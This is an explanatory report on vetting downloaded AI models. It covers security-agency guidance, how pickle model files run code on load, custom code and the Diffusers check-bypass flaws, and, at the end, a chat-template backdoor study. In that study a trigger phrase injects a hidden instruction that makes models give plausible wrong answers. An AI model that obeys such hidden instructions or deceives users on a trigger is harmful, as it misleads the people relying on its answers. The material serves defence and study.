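# Vetting imported pre-trained models before use: isolated inspection and malicious-code scanning

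## What an imported model contains and what the security agencies advise

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that someone else has already trained and that an organisation obtains to use as is or to tune further. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates predictions from input data, and training as the process that sets or improves its parameters. A large language model has billions of these parameters, or weights, which are numbers, and finding good values for them takes a great deal of data and computing time. Anyone who downloads trained weights avoids that work but also receives files prepared by a stranger, often known only by an account name.

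In April 2024, seven security agencies from five countries advised organisations to inspect imported pre-trained models in a separate environment and scan them for malicious code before running them. Whether that advice works depends on what the model files contain and what a computer does when it opens them.

### What the files are, and what loading does

Developers publish a model as a folder of files called a model repository. The weights take up most of the space. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes. A configuration file lists the settings a software library needs to rebuild the network without its weights, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into the numbered units that a language model processes. Chat models usually come with a template, a short script that turns a conversation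 into the single stretch of text the model receives. Some repositories also hold Python files, because the publisher designed a network that the standard libraries do not include. The library runs this custom code while loading the model if the user permits it.

A model hub is a public site that hosts model repositories; Hugging Face is the best known. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and a user can fetch one with a single line of code that names the publisher and the repository. The library then downloads the files, keeps a copy on disk and loads them without pausing for anyone to inspect them. The publisher can also replace the files later under the same name.

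Loading a model turns its stored files back into objects in memory. The library reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and copies in the numbers from the weight files. Running the model, called inference, comes afterwards and is mostly arithmetic. The computer converts an input into numbers, passes them through the layers and converts the result into an output. During loading, ordinary software processes a file from outside with the permissions of the person who started it, and some storage formats allow that file to carry its own instructions. The main example is pickle, Python's general storage format, whose files consist of instructions that Python executes as it reads them. A malicious model can therefore do damage before anyone gives it an input.

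The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides the possible harms similarly in its guidance on the AI supply chain. In a serialisation attack, someone adds malicious code to the package while saving the model, and the code runs when a user loads the model. A post-install script or a preprocessing routine can also deliver malicious code. Model poisoning changes the model itself and need not involve malicious code. One form is the backdoor, which leaves the model performing normally until a hidden trigger sets it off. The agency also describes an intermediate case, in which an attacker hides pieces of malware in the weights or the metadata, where antivirus software may not scan, and loading or running the model reassembles them.

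### The advice of April 2024

The US National Security Agency (NSA), through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". It does not cover organisations that only use a system another company has deployed. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and CISA encouraged deployers to apply them "as applicable" in its notice of publication, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*.

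The passage on imported models is a single bullet point, in a list of ways to validate an AI system before and during use. Just above that list the agencies state their starting point, that models are software and like other software may have vulnerabilities or "malicious code or properties". The bullet has three parts:

- Do not run models "right away in the enterprise environment", that is, on the systems where the organisation does its daily work.
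- Inspect models carefully, "especially imported pre-trained models", inside a "secure development zone" before considering them for tuning, training or deployment.
- Use AI-specific scanners that the organisation has approved, "if and when available", to detect potential malicious code before deployment.

The agencies do not define the secure development zone, name a scanner, or set a standard that a scanner should meet. Some of their advice on the environment where a model will eventually run could also be used for the zone. For that environment, NSA and its partners recommend hardened containers or virtual machines, network monitoring, and firewalls that admit only listed connections. They also explain a "highly restricted zone", but this is a separate enclave for protecting an organisation's own weights from theft, whereas a vetting zone must stop anything inside an imported model from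 getting out.

The wording has other weaknesses. The agencies warn against *running* a model, but code in a model file can execute on loading, so an engineer who opens the file on an office laptop to inspect it has, on a literal reading, followed the first part of the advice. The word "development" is also a problem because development environments tend to hold source code, passwords and connections to internal services, all likely targets for malicious code. The stated purpose of scanning is "to assure model validity", but a search for malicious code can't do that, because a model with poisoned weights may contain no such code.

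Other items in the same list make up for some of this. The agencies recommend using digital signatures and checksums to confirm each file's origin and integrity, adversarially testing models after modification, assessing the supply chain behind any external model, and continuously scanning for tampering. However, a checksum can only show that a file arrived as its publisher released it, so it doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker.

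### The argument behind the advice

The agencies mostly don't explain the reasoning behind their instructions. The instructions make sense only if four claims are true, and there is an objection to each.

1. An imported model is software from an untrusted source. Many models come from large, identifiable developers, however, and a file that holds nothing but numbers is hardly software at all.
2. Loading or running the model can cause harm. But an organisation can insist on formats and loaders that leave no room for code, and most of the danger in loading then disappears.
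3. Isolation contains that harm. The boundary may have flaws of its own, and it protects nobody once the model has left the zone for production.
4. Inspection and scanning reveal the harm before deployment. An attacker can try out a file on the same scanners before publishing it, and a backdoor in the weights gives them no code to find.

The Australian guidance is relevant to three of these premises. On the first, the Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts part of the objection, saying that using reputable providers is a simple and effective way to reduce risk. But it adds that some risk remains, and that organisations should treat everything they source from the web as untrusted. That seems right, and it means the premise is about what the organisation can verify rather than how many publishers are malicious.

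On the second point, the agency recommends formats whose weight files cannot execute and loading options that accept only weights, and finds that these "rarely have significant downsides". This supports the objection but does not refute the premise, because a program must still read the file, even in a harmless format. The same guidance reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI frameworks and libraries, some of which allowed attackers to run code remotely.

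The fourth premise is the weakest. The agency cites 2025 research that found people still upload serialised model files containing malicious content to popular sharing platforms, and that the platforms' security checks fail to flag them. New ways of hiding malware can get past many of these checks because of how the checks work.

Isolation and detection depend on each other. If isolation fails, malicious code in the model can infect the organisation during the inspection. If detection fails, the model passes into production and can do the harm there that it did not do under observation. An organisation can reduce this second risk by keeping the model confined for as long as it is in use, which is consistent with the agencies' separate advice to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines. Confinement in production limits what malicious code can reach, but it does not protect against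 a backdoor that causes harm through the model's answers, because the organisation deployed the model to use those answers.

### What later official texts have kept

The main official texts published since 2024 split up the 2024 advice, keeping some parts and changing the purpose of others. The nearest successor is the Australian guidance, first published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026 with seven partner agencies. Five of the seven agencies that issued the 2024 advice, including NSA, are listed on the revision, but CISA and the FBI are not.

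The other guidance is British and European. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary. The law firm Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* dates the code and its guide to 31 January 2025 and describes the plan to base an ETSI standard on them. ETSI published the European standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

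In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing "control overlays", which are sets of security controls selected from its general catalogue and tailored to AI. In an annotated outline published in January, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST planned a first public draft by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because of a September 2026 executive order on terminology, contained a concept paper and the January outline but no overlay.

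The advice on isolated inspection has weakened the most in these texts. The summary of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists a new section on quarantine and testing, but that section covers data. Organisations should keep external data on dedicated isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after verifying a base level of security. The 2024 procedure was nearly the same but applied to models. For models, the current advice is to "validate them at the point of retrieval" and then monitor their performance continuously. The agencies do not specify where to validate them, which is odd given that they describe model files as a way to spread malware. Their advice to analyse AI software with malware scanning and with static and dynamic testing would fill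 part of the gap for an organisation that counts models as software.

ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical separation and minimal access rights, to protect training data. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* links the same requirement to the risks of leaks, tampering and unauthorised deployment, and refers readers to the 2024 joint guidance. The agencies' "secure development zone" has the opposite purpose, which is to protect the rest of the organisation from unvetted files inside the zone. An organisation that used its tuning environment as this zone would be opening those files next to its most sensitive data.

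British guidance on scanning has improved. In one of the guide's worked examples, a company builds a fraud-detection system on a third-party base model. The UK government suggests that the company scan the model "for vulnerabilities such as serialization attacks", store approved models in an internal repository, and allow only those into production. This is more specific than the 2024 text because it names an attack to look for and makes a model's use in production depend on the scan result.

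The Australian guidance recommends that organisations consider model scanners, but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and that users should assess it themselves before relying on the tools. This warning was absent in 2024, although the earlier phrase "organization-approved" implicitly left that judgement to the organisation.

ETSI's standard requires anyone who uses an external model to assess the risks, write a justification if the model is poorly documented or poorly secured, and rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It does not require them to scan the model for malicious code. Evaluations test behaviour, so they can reveal faults that a malware scanner would miss, but running them means loading the model, and the standard does not require this to be done in isolation.

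In its outline, NIST proposes that organisations scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals, using tools that take account of "different model artifacts". It also lists separate test environments, process isolation and provenance as candidate controls, but has not yet written explanatory text for them. The one entry on malicious code that NIST has written out deals mainly with commands that arrive through a model's inputs and does not cover code inside the model's files.

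The newer texts' main additions concern the stage before inspection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to choose secure file formats where possible and to keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of model components, but acknowledges that some developer provisions are less applicable to open-source models, the kind found on public hubs. The 2024 list of validation measures barely covers choosing a format that cannot carry code, which is a different strategy from searching files for code. It mentions Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and descriptive text, as an example of a file worth encrypting.

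## How a pickle file runs code while it loads

Python already had pickle when machine-learning libraries first needed a way to save models. Pickle can store almost any Python object as instructions for rebuilding it. Whoever writes the file chooses those instructions, so the second premise of the agencies' advice, that loading a model can cause harm, holds for pickle files from an unknown source.

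### Why the format stores instructions

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects that point to one another. Serialization turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that the program can write to disk or send over a network, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. For simple data, the bytes can just describe values, as they do in JSON, a text format common on the web. JSON can hold numbers, text, lists and tables of named values, but by default it can't hold an object of a programmer-defined class, such as a layer of a neural network.

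According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, a pickle file stores an object's own data, but only the name of its class and the module where Python can find it. When the file loads, Python imports the module, creates an empty object of that class and fills in the saved data. A developer can therefore fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix.

Some objects need extra code to run when they are loaded. The documentation gives the example of a class that reads a text file and remembers which line it has reached. Pickle can't store an open file, so when someone loads the object, the class's code reopens the text file and reads forward to the saved line. A class can also define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle file, then calls the function when the file is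 loaded. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor, the grid of numbers in which a library keeps weights, whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads the numbers from a separate file.

Even a legitimate pickle file may import modules, call functions and open other files. The format has no fixed list of functions suitable for rebuilding objects. Python's developers warn at the top of the documentation that the pickle module "is not secure" and that users should load only data they trust.

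Python once had some checks on what a pickle could call, but its developers removed them in version 2.3. In comments in Python's source code, they describe the change as abandoning "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to support that claim, and they saw no use case that would justify doing it.

### The pickle machine

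The same comments describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer that exists only in software. Its instructions are opcodes of one byte each, some of them followed by an argument such as a number or a piece of text. The machine has two places to keep objects:

- The stack is a pile. Most opcodes put an object on top of it or take objects off the top.
- The memo is a numbered store. It lets a file use one object in several places, so that a list that appeared twice in the original is still a single list after loading.

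The machine executes each opcode once, from first to last, until it reaches STOP, and then returns the object on top of the stack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* has a minimal example, a file that stores one sentence and doesn't import or call anything. Its five opcodes give the format version, give the length of what follows, put the sentence on the stack, copy it to the memo and stop.

The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, concedes that a reader might wonder how such a limited format could be unsafe. It is unsafe because some opcodes fetch ordinary Python functions and call them, and these functions can loop, calculate and do anything else that Python can do. The comments in Python's source state that, for the most part, the machine has "no function calls", but that is true only of its built-in repertoire.

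### Two files, one opcode at a time

The first example, shown below, is a small version of what a real model file contains. It rebuilds an OrderedDict, a Python table that keeps its named entries in order, with one entry, the number 0 under the name "bias". PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) shows that PyTorch, the main library for developing models, collects a model's weights in an OrderedDict called a state dict, under names such as "weight" and "bias". The listing omits the version marker and the memo opcodes that Python normally adds. The top of the stack is on the right.

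| Opcode and argument | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `collections OrderedDict` | Imports the module `collections` and fetches the class `OrderedDict` | the class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | the class, `()` |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | an empty OrderedDict |
| BINUNICODE `bias` | Adds a piece of text | the OrderedDict, `bias` |
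| BININT1 `0` | Adds a number | the OrderedDict, `bias`, `0` |
| SETITEM | Stores the number under that name | the OrderedDict with its entry |
| STOP | Returns the top object and halts | empty |

The second file stores no object worth having. It prints the word "hello" on the screen of whoever loads it.

| Opcode and argument | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Imports the module `builtins` and fetches the function `print` | the function |
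| BINUNICODE `hello` | Adds a piece of text | the function, `hello` |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of one argument | the function, `(hello)` |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with that argument, and "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| STOP | Returns the top object and halts | empty |

GLOBAL and REDUCE work the same way in both files. In Python's source code for the machine, REDUCE takes the arguments off the stack, calls whatever is beneath them with those arguments, and puts the result in its place. It does not check whether the function is related to rebuilding an object. `OrderedDict` returns a container, but `print` writes to the screen and returns `None`, Python's empty value, so the loading program receives `None` where it expected a model.

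An attacker's file has the same structure as the second one, with a more dangerous function in place of `print`. Pickle stores functions by name, so a file can call only functions that the loading computer already has, but this restriction gives very little protection. Hugging Face points out that Python comes with `exec`, which runs text as a program. An attacker can put any code into the file as text and have `exec` run it.

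A malicious file can also load without any visible fault. In another of Hugging Face's examples, someone adds a call to a file that stores a sentence. When loaded, the file prints an unwanted message and then returns the sentence intact. STOP returns only the top object on the stack, so the result of the added call stays underneath, where the user never sees it. A model that loads and works normally may therefore still have run an attacker's code. A file that fails to load may have run it too, because the machine executes opcodes as it reaches them, and a later error does not undo a call it has already made.

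### Opcodes that import, invoke and alter

Most opcodes only move numbers, text and containers around. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ones that matter for security into three groups: import, invoke and alter.

Import opcodes fetch a global, meaning a Python function or class that the file names. GLOBAL reads the name directly from the file. STACK_GLOBAL takes it from the stack, where earlier opcodes have put it as ordinary text. The EXT opcodes, introduced in Python 2.3, give a number that Python looks up in a table to find the global. An earlier opcode in the same file can change that table during loading, so the number alone isn't enough to determine what an EXT opcode will import.

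Trail of Bits notes that GLOBAL is dangerous even when no REDUCE follows, because it imports a module and importing a module runs the code in it. This seems to give an attacker fewer options than a call, since the victim's computer must have a module that does something useful to the attacker when imported.

Invoke opcodes use what an import has fetched. REDUCE calls a function or class with arguments from the stack. NEWOBJ creates an object by calling its class's `__new__` method. BUILD restores an object's saved state, calling the class's `__setstate__` method if it has one. The text-reading class in the Python documentation reopens its file in `__setstate__`, so a BUILD opcode can run code that accesses the disk even though no function name appears next to the opcode.

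The alter opcodes can change data outside the file, although they look the most harmless. SETITEM stores an entry in a table, and APPEND adds an item to a list. In the OrderedDict example, SETITEM changed a table that the file had just created. But the machine doesn't check where a table came from. If an import opcode has fetched a table that Python or a library keeps for its own use, SETITEM changes that table for the rest of the program. For example, Qin and colleagues found that an attacker can redirect a number in the EXT lookup table to a dangerous function.

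In the attacks that Qin and colleagues describe, an import comes first and a later call or change does the damage. Harmless files follow the same sequence, because loading any complex object requires it. A list of a file's opcodes is therefore not enough to tell malicious files from harmless ones, and the names of the globals help only partly. For example, many harmless image-recognition models import `getattr`, which looks up a named part of an object and is also useful in attacks.

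### From the pickle to the model file

A model file is often an archive with a pickle inside. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved models as uncompressed ZIP archives, usually with names ending in `.pt` or `.pth`. Such an archive contains:

- `data.pkl`, which is the pickle itself;
- a folder named `data`, with the weights as raw numbers, one file for each block of storage;
- two small files that record the byte order and the format version.

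The pickle is a comparatively short program that describes how the tensors fit together. It leaves out the raw numbers, which make up nearly all of a large model. To load the model, PyTorch opens the archive and executes `data.pkl`. For each ordinary tensor, the program names one of PyTorch's own rebuilding functions and calls it, and the function attaches the right block of numbers. Loading a normal PyTorch file therefore involves many function calls, all through the same opcodes as the two examples above.

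Other libraries wrap their pickles differently. NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit uses TAR archives that contain a pickle-based file, and joblib, a Python library for storing large data, can read pickles in several compressed formats. Files from NumPy, the main Python library for numerical arrays, sometimes need pickle and sometimes don't. A file's extension therefore suggests but doesn't settle whether loading it runs a pickle, so Qin and colleagues define a pickle-based model as any model file that a library can load only by executing at least one pickle.

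Kellas and colleagues note that the pickle machine is part of the Python interpreter. The machine does not isolate the functions a pickle calls, so they run in the same process as the program loading the model, with the same permissions. If the user who started the program can read a folder of passwords, change source code or connect to an internal database, so can the code in the pickle.

Loading a PyTorch model usually takes two commands. The first, `torch.load`, turns the file into a state dict, and the second copies the weights from the state dict into a network. Code in the pickle runs during the first command, before the network has its weights or receives any input.

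Even inspecting a pickle file can run the code inside it. Python's pickle module has a command that displays a file's contents, but it does so by loading the file. For files from untrusted sources, Python's documentation recommends `pickletools`, which lists the opcodes without executing them.

Since PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` by default refuses any global outside a permitted set, so it would reject the `print` file. A pickle file can still load any global if a user or another library turns this restriction off, or if a program loads the file with Python's own pickle module.

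### How common pickle still is

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of them. The publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The researchers began with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. They counted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had already returned a valid result for them. They checked the other 1,266 themselves, which for PyTorch formats meant trying to load the file in an isolated container. Of the 1,266, 685 were pickle, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible.

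Kellas and colleagues found a much higher figure in an earlier survey. They measured popular repositories at ten points over about two years, again with a threshold of 1,000 monthly downloads. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories in the sample contained pickle models. The repositories with pickle models together had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising.

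The two surveys covered different sets of repositories, so their percentages don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only those less than about a year old. Kellas and colleagues also judged formats by file extension, which can overcount, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the extension was wrong for only 580 of 10,125 files in the later survey. Most likely, publishers of new models have largely moved to other formats, while many older models have not been converted.

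An organisation choosing a recent, popular model can usually find one without pickle, which supports the objection that choosing the right format removes most of the danger in loading. An organisation that depends on an older or more specialised model has fewer options. Neither survey covers the many repositories with few downloads, where a newly uploaded malicious model would start out.

Users don't always have to load the pickle file in a repository, because many repositories hold the same model in both pickle and Safetensors. Repositories with both formats accounted for about 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, while those with only pickle accounted for more than 400 million.

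### Why pickle persists

Programmers use pickle partly because it is convenient. They can save almost any Python object with one line of code, without designing a file format first. LWN, a news site for software developers, observes that pickle is mostly safe when a program uses it to send data to itself. In machine learning, however, strangers use it to share models, so the risk falls on the person who loads a model rather than the programmer who saved it.

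PyTorch then made pickle, already a convenient choice, a standard way to save models. In a thread on the PyTorch forum, *Is new serialization format documented?*, a user asked about reading PyTorch files from Lua, the language of PyTorch's predecessor. The respondent explained that the older library used its own format, written from scratch, whereas PyTorch relied on pickle. They acknowledged that this gave the developers less control, but thought it made saving very robust and wasn't worth changing. The discussion was about compatibility, and the reply did not mention untrusted files.

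Current versions of Python can also still read the oldest pickles, because Python's developers do not remove opcodes or change what they mean. This is useful to anyone with an archive of models, but it gives publishers little reason to convert files that already work. Kellas and colleagues add that converting between formats still causes compatibility problems, and that publishers who convert a model often keep the pickle version for users with older software.

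Some libraries depend on pickle because they save whole model objects, including classes of their own, although PyTorch recommends saving just the state dict. PyTorch's restricted loader rejects such a file unless the user permits those classes. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched off the restriction in their own loading function. Kellas and colleagues examined flair's English model for recognising names, which had been downloaded more than a million times by then, and found it harmless. But anyone who loads a flair model in the documented way runs the unrestricted pickle machine, perhaps without knowing that PyTorch has a safer default.

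## Code and instructions outside the weights: custom code, templates and loader flaws

Avoiding pickle closes off one way for a model to run code, but a model repository holds files besides the weights. In 2024 the agencies advised scanning for malicious code but did not define the term, which could cover at least four things that take effect at different times.

| What is in the repository | Example | When it takes effect |
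|---|---|---|
| Code inside the weight file | A pickle that calls `exec` | When a program loads the file |
| Custom code beside the weights | A Python file that defines a new kind of network | When a library loads the model with the user's permission |
| Instructions that steer the model or its user | A chat template that adds a hidden order | When someone uses the model |
| Data that exploits a bug in the loader | A file that a correct loader would refuse or treat as plain data | When a flawed version of the loader reads it |

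A format that holds only numbers keeps code out of the weight file, refusing custom code keeps the Python files from running, and updating the loader fixes its known bugs. None of these measures affects an instruction that steers the model, because the model receives it as ordinary text.

Formats other than pickle can also carry code inside a model file. In Keras, a machine-learning library, Lambda layers let a model file run arbitrary code (CVE-2024-3660). *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites an advisory on this from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

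### How a library comes to run custom code

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, already contains the code for many network designs. For a design that it lacks, the model's configuration file can have an entry named `auto_map`, which links one of the library's general classes to a Python file in the repository. Loading then goes as follows:

1. The library finds the `auto_map` entry and checks a setting named `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default.
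2. If the setting is off and the model needs the custom code, loading stops with an error. The message invites the user to read the code and switch the setting on.
3. If the setting is on, the library downloads the Python file and imports it, which runs the statements in it.
4. The library builds the network from the class in that file and copies in the weights.

The imported code runs with the same permissions as the program that loads the model, like a function that a pickle calls. Storing the weights in Safetensors doesn't change this. The setting records the user's consent, but the library doesn't check what the code does.

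Publishers ship this code so that users of a new design don't have to write their own. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file defining the model's configuration. But an attacker can copy a harmless model, add a few malicious lines to its Python files and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker who has taken over a respected publisher's account can add such lines to the original repository, where users are more likely to have switched the setting on.

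### Custom code on five model hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on Hugging Face, two similar hubs (OpenCSG and ModelScope) and two small collections (PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab). Their counts add up to 46,097, including 36,697 on Hugging Face. Those make up only 1.74% of the models there, but publishers added 4,898 new ones in April 2025 alone.

The total is probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted a repository if it had a custom-code tag or contained a Python file with one of several typical names, such as one starting with `modeling_`, but Transformers loads such a file only if the configuration points to it. Some models probably also appear twice, because OpenCSG began copying repositories from other sources in 2024.

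Many Python files in these repositories never run during loading. To exclude them, the researchers traced which functions the loading process can reach, and kept 67,009 of 128,487 files. They then ran four static analysis tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for insecure patterns, while YARA compares files with signatures of known malware and other recognisable content. The table gives the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool raised an alert.

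| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |

These percentages look alarming until one sees what the alerts were about. On Hugging Face:

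- 78% of Bandit's alerts were for `assert`, an ordinary Python statement that checks an assumption. Another 11% were for hard-coded passwords. Bandit looks for suspicious variable names, including "token", which in a language model's code usually means a unit of text, so many of these are probably false alarms.
- 98% of CodeQL's alerts were for possible timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a comparison takes. Siddiq and colleagues see a sign of poor security habits. The word "token" may be to blame here as well, since tokenizer code compares tokens all the time.
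- 83% of YARA's matches were for the signature of a file format for 3D engineering models. About 8% were for signs of code that detects a virtual machine.
- Semgrep's alerts are more relevant. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle. A user who chooses a repository for its Safetensors weights may still load a pickle if the custom code opens one.

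The results include no confirmed malware. Siddiq and colleagues call the virtual-machine matches malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results they say only that such matches indicate environment checks. The more cautious reading seems right. Malware uses these checks to hide malicious behavior during analysis, but a signature match doesn't establish how a program uses the result of the check.

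The researchers also tried ClamAV, an antivirus program, and three scanners made for models: PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None flagged anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine serialized model files, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files next to the weights are safe.

So neither kind of tool can settle whether custom code is safe. A reviewer often can by reading it. The study covers 67,009 files across 46,097 repositories, or about one and a half files per repository, which suggests that this is less work than it sounds. The reviewer still has to watch for code that fetches more code from elsewhere, and for Python's dynamic features, which can hide a connection between files from the researchers' tracing.

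An organisation can't rely on model hubs to vet custom code. As of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found documented automated scanning on only one of the five hubs they examined, Hugging Face. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution by hand, and PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository. None of the five hubs offered comprehensive sandboxing for custom code.

### What developers make of the setting

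The same study examined 612 online discussions of `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent, `trust_repo`. Most were GitHub issues and proposed code changes, and the rest came from GitHub discussions, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum. The researchers sorted the discussions by the concerns developers raised.

Some developers feared malicious code or worked under rules that forbade remote code. Others just wanted their model to load, and reported that the setting did not work in every part of the library or that their cloud provider blocked remote code. Some avoided the setting by copying the model's files and editing them by hand.

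Many users wrongly assumed that the setting only allowed the library to read metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which fixes the exact version of a repository to download. A user who believes the setting is about metadata has not really consented to running code, and one who thinks it fixes the version may run code that nobody has reviewed.

The sample can't show how common these mistakes are among all users, because it contains only people who wrote about the setting. The two researchers who selected the discussions also agreed only moderately on which ones were relevant, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

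### When the check and the load come apart

Even a user who understands the setting and leaves it off depends on the library to enforce it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, failed to enforce it in several situations before version 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani (2026) of Zafran Labs, the research arm of a security company, published the technical details in *FaceHugger* in July 2026. Users downloaded the library more than 8.1 million times that month, according to figures cited by The Hacker News (2026).

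Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. A download function fetched the files and checked whether they included custom code. If they did and `trust_remote_code` was off, it stopped. Otherwise a separate part of the library read the configuration again, located any custom code and ran it. This second part relied on the check already made, so any code that the download function missed would run without permission. That could happen in three ways, each with its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities:

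- CVE-2026-44827: The two parts used different rules to recognise custom code. A file with a particular name passed the check unnoticed, and the loader then ran it.
- CVE-2026-45804: The download function fetched the configuration first and the other files in a separate request. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could slip in code that the check had not covered. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, but with a popular model an attacker could keep trying until some downloads fell into it.
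- CVE-2026-44513: The check looked in the wrong place or did not happen. If a user combined a model from one repository with code from another, the download function examined the first repository's file list. If the model was already in a local folder, there was nothing to download, and the library skipped the function and its check.

Zaban and Shani class all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Strictly, only CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an advisory in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, gives a more exact cause for CVE-2026-44513: the developers had put the check in the download function instead of where the library loads code.

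Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moves the check to that point, which all custom code passes through, whether it comes from a hub or a local folder. The library raises an error if the user has not allowed the code.

The local-folder flaw is a particular problem for organisations that follow the agencies' advice. They vet a model by downloading it, inspecting the copy and loading it from disk, and older versions of the library skipped the check when loading from a local folder. OSV recommends that users who can't upgrade at once search the local copy for unexpected Python files. This is sensible with any version, because it doesn't rely on the library to detect them.

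Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw in transformers that affects users who enable `trust_remote_code`. In some cases the library reads the configuration from one version of a repository but fetches the Python file from a newer one. It prints a warning but still runs the code, so someone who reviewed the earlier version could run code they have never seen. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem, and Zaban and Shani recommend pinning a revision.

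### Why a chat template is a program

A chat template is harder to recognize as code than custom code is, because it looks like a formatting rule, and it runs even if the user never enables `trust_remote_code`.

The chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a model receives. It goes through the messages in order, adds markers to separate the user's words, the model's words and the operator's standing instructions, and ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. Publishers write most templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations. They need these features because the right format can depend on whether the model may use tools or should reason before it answers. The template is therefore a program, and it runs every time the model receives a message.

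A template should be able to produce only text. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, did not confine templates properly, so a template inside a model file could run code on the user's computer (CVE-2024-34359). The library's developers fixed this loader bug in version 0.2.72.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied an attack that works on fully updated software, because the template does nothing that Jinja2 forbids. The attacker takes a published model, leaves the weights alone and adds fewer than ten lines to the template. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one and m the conversation, then:

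- T′(m) = the hidden instruction followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The hidden instruction comes before the operator's own, in the part of the input that models learn to treat as most authoritative. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so the model cannot behave differently and ordinary test questions will find nothing, however many testers ask.

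### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of the four combinations of template (original or altered) and trigger (present or absent).

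Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was used and the trigger was present, but it hardly changed in the other conditions. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, the attack changed one model's answer about what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become from a priest, which is correct, to a doctor.

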